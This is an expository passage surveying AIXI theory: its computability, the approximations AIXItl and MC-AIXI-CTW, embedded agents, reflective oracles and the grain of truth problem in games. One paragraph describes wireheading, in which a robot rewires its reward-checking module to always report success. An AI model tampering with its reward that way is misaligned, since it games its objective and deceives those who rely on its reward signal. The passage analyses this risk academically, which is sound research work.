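| ε-optimal AIXI | limit computable | $\Sigma_1$-hard* |
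| AIXI with Hutter's original value function | $\Delta_4$ | $\Pi_2$-hard* |
| ε-optimal AIXI with the original value function | $\Delta_3$ | $\Pi_2$-hard* |

\* for some universal Turing machines

A program can approximate the probability of a sequence from below, with estimates that only rise. Prediction is harder because it requires dividing the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one, and this ratio can rise or fall as the estimates improve. If the estimates are 0.02 for the longer sequence and 0.04 for the shorter, the ratio is 0.5. It falls to 0.4 if the second estimate rises to 0.05, and returns to 0.5 if the first then rises to 0.025. The ratio converges, but no intermediate value is a reliable lower or upper bound.

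One way to address the mixture's missing probability is to exclude programs that eventually stop producing output, but this requires determining which programs produce output forever. A program does so if, for every $n$, there is a step at which it outputs its $n$th symbol, and this question has the same form as whether a program halts on every input. Solomonoff instead rescaled the probabilities at each step, which keeps predictions limit computable.

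Even an ε-optimal version of AIXI can be as hard to compute as the halting problem. Leike and Hutter show this with a prior that gives large weight to an environment in which the agent sometimes has to bet on whether a certain program halts. One action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts; if it doesn't, the environment produces no further percepts. The values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8, so an agent within 1/9 of the optimum has to choose correctly every time.

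### Why ties matter

AIXI is harder to compute than ε-optimal AIXI because of ties, which cause trouble even in a known, computable environment. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1/2, plus $2^{-k}$ if program P stops at step $k$. Lever B works the same way with program Q. Running each program for seven steps gives both rewards to within 0.01, so an agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 can then choose. The better lever is the one whose program stops first, and no program can always identify it. If neither program ever stops, the levers are equally good, but an agent that waits for a difference will never choose.

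In this example, the guesses settle because the agent can guess A and switch to B only if Q stops first. Leike and Hutter prove in general that the optimal policy for a known computable environment is limit computable, and that an ε-optimal policy is computable.

AIXI has a harder problem because the values of its actions are only limit computable. The estimates for two actions eventually stay in the right order if their values differ, but if their values are equal, the order may keep changing, so the agent's guess about the best action may never settle. A rule such as "take action α in a tie" doesn't help, because the agent would have to know that there is a tie.

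Leike describes a lower semicomputable environment where this makes the optimal policy $\Pi_2$-hard. The environment is a mixture of components $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$ defined using some program. Action β gives a reward of 1 forever in every component. Action α gives the same reward in $\rho_i$ only if the program stops on input $i$. The two actions are equally good exactly when the program stops on every input. An agent that prefers α in ties chooses α in that case and β otherwise, so its choices show which programs stop on every input.

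An agent that preferred β in ties could always choose β here, so the difficulty depends on the rule for ties. It also concerns one specially built environment. Leike writes that AIXI is not limit computable, but for AIXI itself, with the value function that the thesis recommends, the proven lower bound is only $\Sigma_1$-hardness. So the theorems leave open whether exact AIXI is limit computable for some choice of universal Turing machine and rule for ties.

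Accepting a small loss avoids the problem. One method is to keep the current guess until another action's estimated value is higher by some margin, say 0.01. Once all the estimates are within 0.002 of the true values, each switch raises the true value by at least 0.006. Only finitely many such switches are possible, so the guess settles on an action whose value is within 0.014 of the best.

Small losses at every step add up, so the margin for each decision has to be smaller than the $\varepsilon$ allowed for the whole policy. With geometric discounting, it is about $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter note that $\varepsilon$ can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate, so they don't consider the restriction to ε-optimal policies serious.

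### The corrected value function

These results use the value function from the first section, which counts every reward the agent receives. In 2005 Hutter had instead defined AIXI's value for an infinite horizon as the limit, as $m$ goes to infinity, of the expected reward over histories that last until step $m$. If an environment may stop producing percepts, this definition ignores all rewards on histories that end.

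Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. Action β gives a reward of 0.01 and no reward after that, but the environment goes on forever. An agent that maximises expected reward takes α. Under the 2005 definition, α is worth nothing and the agent takes β.

The old definition is also harder to compute, because the agent has to find out which histories go on forever. This moves both AIXI and ε-optimal AIXI up one level in the arithmetical hierarchy, so even ε-optimal AIXI is not limit computable for some universal Turing machines. The extra level disappears if the agent has a fixed lifespan instead of an infinite horizon. Leike calls the change of definition a minor technical correction, and it makes no difference in environments that are certain to continue.

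*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends the analysis to agents with other utility functions. It obtains slightly better computability results when it treats the missing probability as ignorance rather than as a chance of death.

### AIXItl

Hutter proposed a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl, which considers only policies whose programs have at most $l$ bits and take at most $t$ computing steps per action. Along with each action, every policy outputs a rating, which is its estimate of how much reward it will earn under AIXI's mixture.

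1. Before it begins to act, AIXItl goes through all proofs up to a certain length. It keeps the policies for which it finds a proof that their ratings are never too high.
2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits, and gives a rating of zero to any program that doesn't finish within $t$ steps.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far and takes the action of the one with the highest rating.

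The proofs prevent a bad policy from being selected because of an exaggerated rating. At every step, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as the rating of any other policy within the limits that has such a proof.

Each action takes on the order of $2^l \times t$ operations, because there are about $2^l$ programs to run. With $l = 100$ and $t$ equal to a million, this is about $10^{36}$ operations. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second would need about 40 billion years for a single action. The agent must also search for proofs, but only once.

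Leike objects that AIXItl does not converge to AIXI. AIXItl also needs a system of axioms for its proofs. If the axioms are too weak, it can't prove the ratings of many good policies, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem every consistent system of this kind leaves some true statements about programs unproved. If the axioms are so strong that they contradict each other, it can prove any rating, including false ones.

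Leike prefers to run the guessing procedure for ε-optimal AIXI for a fixed number of computing steps and act on the latest guess. As the number of steps grows, the guess settles on an action that is nearly optimal for AIXI's mixture. This method is no more practical than AIXItl, but Leike considers it a better example of a computable general agent.

### MC-AIXI-CTW: a smaller mixture

MC-AIXI-CTW, published in 2011 by Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, was the first practical approximation of AIXI. It replaced AIXI's two computationally demanding parts, the mixture over all programs and the search through all futures. Context-tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression, provides the replacement mixture, and the agent plans with random, or Monte Carlo (MC), simulations.

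Context-tree weighting predicts a sequence one bit at a time. Each candidate model is a tree that looks at the most recent bits of the history, and different branches may look back different distances. At the end of each branch, the model counts which bits have followed this context. If a 1 followed on $b$ of $n$ occasions, the predicted probability of a 1 is

$$\frac{b + \tfrac12}{n + 1}.$$

Suppose the bits alternate between 0 and 1. A model that ignores the past gives each bit a probability of roughly 1/2. A model that uses the previous bit soon learns that 1 follows 0 and 0 follows 1. After eight alternating bits, the second model has given the sequence 70 times the probability the first gave it, so Bayes' rule multiplies its weight relative to the first by 70.

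The number of trees grows extremely fast with the maximum depth. There are 26 trees of depth at most 3, 458,330 of depth at most 5, and more than $2^{512}$ of depth at most 10. The method nevertheless calculates the exact mixture over all of them. It keeps one large tree and stores a number $P_w$ at each node:

$$P_w = \tfrac12 P_{\text{count}} + \tfrac12 P_w^{(0)} P_w^{(1)}.$$

Here $P_{\text{count}}$ is the probability of the bits seen in this context if the model looks no further back. The product covers all the models that look further back, with one factor for each value of the next earlier bit. Expanding the formula from the root gives every tree exactly once, with a weight that decreases as the tree gets more complicated. Each new bit affects only one path through the large tree, so at depth 10 an update changes 11 nodes. The weights serve the same purpose as $2^{-K(\nu)}$ in AIXI,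 but are computable.

To use this method, the agent encodes actions, observations and rewards as bits. It predicts the bits of each observation and reward, and uses its own actions only as context. With 4 actions, 16 observations and a reward of 0 or 1, each step takes 7 bits, so a tree of depth 28 covers the last four steps.

Such a mixture covers only environments where the next percept depends on a limited number of recent actions and percepts. For example, no tree of limited depth can describe the environment that rewards the left lever at prime-numbered steps. This restriction brings back most of the assumptions that AIXI drops, because the last 28 bits form a state that the agent can always see, and there are finitely many such states.

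A form of ergodicity also returns, though less obviously. The formula for the predicted probability averages over all possible biases of a coin, with zero prior probability for a bias of exactly 0 or 1. So the agent is certain that every percept remains possible after every history, and therefore that it can get from any state to any other. If it falls into a trap and sees the same bit 99 times in a row in the same context, it still gives the other bit a probability of 0.005. The agent can learn that a trap is very hard to leave, but only after spending time there.

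### MC-AIXI-CTW: planning by simulation

Even when the mixture is quick to compute, the full expectimax search takes too long. With 4 actions and 32 percepts, there are 128 possible continuations at every step and more than four trillion over six steps. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples possible futures using Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of method that had recently improved Go programs.

Each simulation starts from the current history $h$. The agent picks an action, draws a percept at random from its mixture, and repeats this until it reaches a part of the tree that it has not yet explored. From there it chooses actions at random until the planning horizon. Then it adds the total reward to the averages of all the actions along the way. In the explored part of the tree, it picks the action with the highest

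$$\hat V(h,a) + C \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$

where $\hat V$ is the average reward from earlier simulations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $N(h)$ counts the visits to this point, $N(h,a)$ counts how often the agent tried action $a$ there, and $C$ is a constant. The second term is large for actions the agent has rarely simulated, so it doesn't dismiss them after a few unlucky runs. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the values that the full search would give. This exploration takes place only in simulation, so it doesn't replace the exploration of the real environment that AIXI may neglect.

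Veness and colleagues tested the agent on mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its surroundings, and several other small problems. The agent received no rules and had to learn from percepts alone.

One of the tests was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss $-1$. The best policy is to play scissors on every random round. Every move has an expected reward of 0 on such a round, but scissors loses to rock one time in three, and the agent can then win the next round with paper. Each random round therefore leads to an average of a third of an extra round and a third of a point, for a total of $\tfrac13 / \tfrac43 = 0.25$ points per round. An agent that looks only one round ahead would not prefer scissors to the other moves.

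With enough experience, MC-AIXI-CTW came close to the best possible average reward in the small problems, including this one. In Pac-Man it learned sensible behaviour, such as collecting food and avoiding ghosts, but did not play perfectly. Five years later, Leike wrote that neural networks such as DQN easily outperformed approximations of this kind. Leike also regards AIXI as an abstract description of what a general agent does rather than a plan for building one.

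### Gridworlds in 2017

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter used small grids to compare AIXI-like agents with the alternatives that theory recommends. In the main task, the agent had to find a tile that sometimes dispenses a reward. All the agents planned by Monte Carlo tree search and used models made for grids instead of context trees. In one version, the agent knew the grid's layout and was uncertain only about where the dispenser was, so there was one candidate environment for each possible tile. In another, it had to learn the layout too, and it earned less reward.

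Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal and AIXI is not, but the Bayesian agent did better in these experiments. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one possible location, goes there and waits, which is a slow way to search if the dispenser often gives nothing. If the location is further away than the agent can plan, it finds no plan that leads to reward and wanders aimlessly. The Bayesian agent considers all locations at once, so there is usually a promising tile nearby. The guarantee for Thompson sampling assumes perfect planning and unlimited time, and the agents in these experiments had neither.

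The experiments also compared agents that seek information instead of reward. An agent that sought surprising percepts could get stuck in front of a source of random noise, because the noise stays unpredictable. An agent that sought information about which environment it was in stopped seeking out the noise, because noise doesn't help to tell the candidate environments apart.

### Logical features in place of recent bits

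Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, still considered it an open question whether AIXI has a good practical approximation. Their agent keeps the two main parts of MC-AIXI-CTW, but each node in its context tree tests whether a statement about the whole history is true, instead of testing a recent bit. For an agent that manages an epidemic, such a statement might be that infections have risen for three weeks. A few of these tests can capture something that would require a very deep tree of raw bits.

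The agent has to find the useful statements in a large set of candidates. Yang-Zhao and colleagues adapt Hutter's 2009 code-length criterion for grouping histories. They keep the code length of the rewards and a penalty for complicated groupings, but drop the code length of the sequence of groups because it doesn't depend on reward and can favour groupings that are easy to describe but useless.

Finding the best set of statements by this criterion would take too long, so the agent uses a shortcut:

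1. For each possible reward, it asks in which situations this reward is unusually likely. The threshold can be lower for rare rewards, since a method that aimed only at overall accuracy would tend to ignore them.
2. It draws many random subsets of the statements and, in each, removes those that make no difference to the answers.
3. It keeps the statements that survive in a large enough share of the subsets in which they appear.

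A context tree then learns to predict the next group and reward from the current group and action. This treats the groups as the states of an MDP, so the method again assumes finitely many, fully observable states. With 20 statements there are up to $2^{20}$ groups, or about a million. People must supply suitable statements or rules for generating them, but the groups can reflect events from any point in the past, unlike a window of recent bits. Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks, where people are nodes and infections spread along the links between them. They report that the results support the design, which they called the richest direct approximation of AIXI at the time.

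In 2023 Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter presented a successor, DynamicHedgeAIXI, and again tested it on epidemic control. A human operator can add new candidate models while the agent is running, and the agent adjusts its prior to make room for them.

In 2026, Genewein and colleagues used AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence, but noted that neither AIXI nor the associated measure of intelligence is computable. They discussed four ways AI might advance from human level to superintelligence, none of which involves approximating AIXI directly: larger systems of the current kind, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI.

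## The agent outside its world, and worlds with other agents

Every agent described so far, from Q-learning to AIXI, stands outside its environment, and the two interact only through the agent's actions and the percepts it receives. Leike calls this the dualistic model. AIXI shares this assumption with ordinary reinforcement learning, though the table of four assumptions leaves it out. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

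The model is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, because nothing that happens on the board can change the program. It often fails for a robot, because the robot's computer is part of the physical world it acts in.

### What the assumption does to value

The definition of the value $V_\nu^\pi$ takes for granted that the agent will follow $\pi$ at every future step, whatever happens in the meantime.

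Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step at its workbench and nothing elsewhere. The long route to the bench takes 20 steps. The short one takes 10 but passes a magnet that erases the robot's program. Without a program, the robot follows no policy, so it never reaches the bench and earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a calculation that leaves out this damage still gives the short route the higher value, about 0.90 compared with 0.82 for the long one.

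A dualistic model can represent the damage as an environment that ignores the agent's actions once the robot has passed the magnet. The short route then correctly has a value of 0. But the robot can't learn this from experience, because the first mistake destroys the program that would learn from it.

Rewards cause a different problem when the agent can tamper with them. A chess program cannot reach the code that computes its reward, but a robot might be able to rewire the module that checks whether it has reached its goal, so that the module always reports 1. This policy has a value close to 1 by definition, since value is calculated from the rewards the agent receives, whether or not they measure what they were supposed to. Researchers call this wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the reward centre of their own brains. Leike expected the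 problem to grow as learning algorithms become capable enough to understand how they are built.

### A second AIXI

A world can also contain other agents. To each agent, the others are part of the environment, and this causes a problem if one of them is another AIXI. In one such world, two AIXIs see each other's actions, and each one's actions determine the other's percepts by a simple rule.

1. The first AIXI's class contains only lower semicomputable environments.
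2. From its point of view, the rules of the world and the second AIXI together form a single environment.
3. Suppose this environment were lower semicomputable. If the second AIXI breaks ties by a fixed rule, exactly one percept can follow each history and action. A program could raise its lower estimates for all percepts until one of them exceeded 1/2, and read the second AIXI's action off that percept.
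4. Such a program would compute AIXI's actions, which no program can do.

The world with the second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's class. The theorem that the first AIXI's predictions converge does not apply there, and neither do results that depend on it. The predictions may still be good, but this is not guaranteed. For example, if one action is plainly the best, the second AIXI may always take it, and a very short program can imitate that.

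Like AIXI, a learning agent that assumes an MDP is more powerful than the worlds it expects. Its actions depend on its whole history, so a world that contains another such learner is generally not an MDP. Leike notes that this makes many multi-agent learning algorithms unstable, since each treats the others as fixed while they keep changing.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had met the same difficulty earlier. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ this way. The theorem requires each player to give positive prior probability to the policies that the others actually follow, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth.

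The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one of the few simple games where this is easy to arrange. At each step, each player cooperates or defects. The table gives the reward for the player on the left.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3/4 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 1/4 |

Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until some step $t$ or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The step $t$ can be infinite. Against a player whose $t$ is infinite, cooperating forever has a value of 0.75. With $\gamma = 0.99$, defecting at once has a value of $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.25 \approx 0.26$. If a player becomes confident enough that the other is about to defect, defecting first has the higher value. In either case the best response is a policy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating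 forever or defecting forever.

If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the class no longer contains every best response. After a defection, the best response may now be to offer cooperation again, which no policy in the class does. Adding this response to the class changes what the other player has to expect, which changes that player's best response, and so on. Including all possible policies doesn't help, because a prior can't give a positive weight to each of uncountably many policies.

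The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses of Bayesian players who consider that same class.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found such a class in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). It relies on a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015. A program can query the oracle to find out whether some program $T$, given the input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Both programs may toss coins, and $T$ may query the same oracle.

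The oracle must answer yes if $T$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$, and no if $T$ outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$. In all other cases it may give either answer or choose at random. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. Then the oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.3 and no for every $p$ above 0.5, but may give either answer or choose at random for $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5.

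Because the oracle can randomise, a program can query it about the program's own output without contradiction. Consider a program that queries whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q > 1/2$, then $1-q < 1/2$ and the oracle must always answer no, which contradicts $q > 1/2$. The same argument rules out $q < 1/2$. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in this borderline case the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

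Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. The program that guesses its answers works with finite tables:

1. At stage $k$, it has a table with the probability of a yes for each of the first $k$ questions, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$.
2. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks whether the table contradicts what they have done so far.
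3. If not, it extends the table by one question and makes it more precise. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and tries a different table.

Each stage has only finitely many tables, and an infinite series of consistent ones exists because a reflective oracle does. The program therefore revises each entry only finitely often, apart from ever finer rounding. A reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem, because it may answer questions about a program that never outputs anything in any way, so its answers don't reveal whether the program stops.

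### A class that contains its own agents

The new class contains every environment that a program with coin tosses and access to the oracle can simulate. If a program may fail to produce a percept, the oracle fills in the missing probability. In the example above, one can query the oracle at more and more values of $p$ to find the point where its answers switch from yes to no. That point, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5, is the completed probability of a 1. The class includes every computable environment, and if the oracle is limit computable, so are all the environments in the class.

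Two further properties solve the grain of truth problem. The first is that the completed mixture over the class also belongs to the class. The second is that in every environment of the class, a program with the oracle can act optimally. To choose between actions α and β, it constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V^*(\alpha) - V^*(\beta) + 1\big),$$

where $V^*(\alpha)$ is the value of taking α and acting optimally afterwards. Then it asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. For values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may say anything, but then both actions are optimal. Ties made exact AIXI hard to compute because the agent could never be sure that there was one. Here the agent doesn't need to know.

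The solution replaces AIXI with an agent, usually called reflective AIXI, that considers a different class of environments, those that programs can compute with access to an oracle. All the agents share the same oracle. A Bayesian agent over this class is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and a computable game played against several such agents is an environment in the class.

### Thompson samplers and approximate equilibria

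A grain of truth is not enough if the agents don't know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, in which two agents each put down a penny with side α or β up. The first agent gets a reward of 1 if the sides match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. Neither agent knows the rules or that the other exists.

Suppose the first agent has a dogmatic prior that leads it to expect zero reward forever if it stops repeating the series α, α, β. The second agent's prior leads it to expect the same if it ever stops playing α. The pennies match in two out of three steps, so the first agent earns 2/3 on average and the second earns 1/3. Either could earn 1 at every step by responding to the other's fixed pattern. But if these expectations are strong enough, both agents repeat their patterns forever. Their behaviour never comes close to an equilibrium, although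 the true environment is in each agent's class.

Thompson sampling avoids this because it explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. Leike and colleagues apply this result to each agent separately:

1. With normalised, computable prior weights, a Thompson sampler over the class is itself a program with access to the oracle.
2. If all the agents are Thompson samplers of this kind, the game and the other agents together form an environment in each agent's class.
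3. Each agent's expected value gap therefore goes to zero, and so does the probability that its gap exceeds any given $\varepsilon$.
4. With $n$ agents, the probability that at least one gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of $n$ such probabilities, which also goes to zero.

When no gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, the agents are in an ε-Nash equilibrium. The theorem holds for every computable game with finitely many agents, whether or not the game is repeated.

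In matching pennies, one can calculate what this means for agents that care only about the next reward. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two agents play α. The first agent could win with probability $\tfrac12 + |q - \tfrac12|$ if it knew $q$, and the second could win with probability $\tfrac12 + |p - \tfrac12|$ if it knew $p$. Their actual chances of winning add up to 1, so their two gaps add up to

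$$|p - \tfrac12| + |q - \tfrac12|.$$

If both gaps are at most 0.01, then $p$ and $q$ both lie between 0.48 and 0.52, so both agents must randomize almost evenly between their two actions.

The equilibrium covers only the histories that occur. If an agent did something that no agent ever does, the others might respond badly, because they have had no chance to learn what happens then.

### Bayesian players in known games

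*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) returns to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players are ordinary Bayesians who know the game. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had claimed in 2016 that their class also solves this problem. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper stated the solution slightly incorrectly and did not prove it. They construct the missing part, a mixture over all policies that a program with the oracle can follow. The mixture is itself such a policy, and each player uses it to predict the others.

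They then prove that Bayesian players with this prior eventually behave almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers infinitely repeated games with computable rewards, in which all players see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. The players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

In matching pennies, players that discount heavily end up choosing almost at random, even though a Bayesian player always has an optimal policy that doesn't involve chance. If the first player expects α from the second with a probability clearly above 1/2, it plays α. The second player has learned to predict this and plays β, so the first player's prediction was wrong. The predictions can be right only if both actions are about equally likely. Each player then values the two actions almost equally, and when the values are exactly equal, the oracle decides at random. The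 same reasoning applies to the program that does the opposite of what the oracle answers.

Several theorems had seemed to show that no such class could exist. In a 2001 theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, small random real numbers alter the payoffs. An exact tie then has probability zero, so rational players never randomise and can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers in the payoffs. The oracle can also influence the players' predictions enough to make two values exactly equal.

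John Nachbar's theorems of 1997 and 2005 require, among other things, that for every random policy in the class there is a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability. The new class violates this condition because it contains a policy that at step $t$ queries the oracle for what the $t$-th program on a list would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each must at some step take an action to which this policy gives zero probability.

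The same construction provides a suitable policy class for Self-AIXI, whose original convergence proof simply assumed that one exists.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they differ on questions whose answers the definition leaves open. Two players with different oracles could lose their grain of truth. To Wyeth and colleagues, a shared oracle seems more plausible for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent that only has to predict itself can use its own oracle.

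### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent could also treat its own actions as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to do this, an agent they call joint AIXI. It uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so the same rules have to explain both. It then plans with its percept predictions.

In AIXI's own mixture, a candidate gains or loses weight only through its predictions of percepts. In the joint mixture, its predictions of the agent's actions count too, so it can gain weight over a candidate that predicts rewards much better. Suppose there are only two candidates. At each step, the first gives the actual action a probability of 0.9 and the actual reward 0.5, while the second gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The first gains weight because $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ is more than $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$, and after 100 steps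 its weight relative to the second has grown by a factor of about 130,000.

If a program generated the actions, the full class would also contain a candidate that predicts both the actions and the environment's responses well. But joint AIXI's own policy lies outside its class, just as AIXI's does. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, where an adversary chooses the actions. They use a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does. But on some sequence of actions, the total probability that the joint mixture gives to the correct rewards goes to zero.

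No program can produce such a sequence, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one itself. Solomonoff's rescaling of the probabilities solves the problem in every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open. They think highly of reflective AIXI. Its class includes its own policy, and it has an anytime algorithm if given a suitable oracle. They consider its main weakness to be that it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would handle self-improvement.

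In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made a more radical proposal, in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. This captures every aspect of being part of the world, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence.

### Universes instead of environments

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, the agent also predicts its actions and percepts together. The candidate hypotheses are now "universes", which assign probabilities to both. The agent's next action can therefore be evidence about what other agents will do.

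This matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays one round against a copy of itself. With the payoffs in the table above, defecting earns 1/4 more than cooperating whatever the copy does, so standard game theory recommends it. But suppose the agent believes that, whichever choice it makes, the copy will make the same one with probability $q$. Then cooperating has an expected reward of $\tfrac34 q$, and defecting has $\tfrac14 q + (1-q) = 1 - \tfrac34 q$. Cooperating is better if $q$ is above 2/3.

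Philosophers call this method evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and since the agent's choice doesn't affect its copy, the theory recommends defecting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two reasons for the evidential theory: it allows new ways to cooperate, and it fits current AI models, which are trained to predict what follows given what came before. Both reasons concern the theory's usefulness and not its correctness, so neither would persuade someone who thinks the causal theory is right.

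The belief that others are similar follows from the preference for short programs. Suppose the agent's algorithm takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing a universe with two copies takes those 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to run the algorithm twice, while describing a universe with a second, unrelated algorithm of the same length takes about 2,000. There are up to $2^{1000}$ such unrelated algorithms, so all of them together get about as much prior weight as the exact copy alone, apart from the few bits for the instruction. An agent with this prior therefore gives a non-negligible probability to having a twin before it sees any evidence.

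The main theorem assumes a grain of truth, which here means that the agent's mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, including the agent itself. The mixture must also give every possible history a positive probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't work out what would follow an action it is certain not to take. Under these conditions, the agents converge to ε-subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to its own beliefs. These beliefs can stay wrong about actions the agents don't take. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents requires further conditions.

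To show that a large class can meet the main assumption, the paper extends reflective oracles to universes. It also proves that there is an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs in its own class can consult.

A universe can describe the robot and the magnet directly, since it can predict that the robot will stop acting sensibly once its program is gone. The value of that universe is then correct. But to find its best response, the agent replaces the predicted actions with a policy of its choice at every future step. Unless its predictions of percepts already include the damage, it again plans as if it could still choose its actions after passing the magnet. Self-AIXI chooses only the next action and predicts the rest of its behaviour, so it could in principle account for the damage if it had some way to learn about it beforehand.
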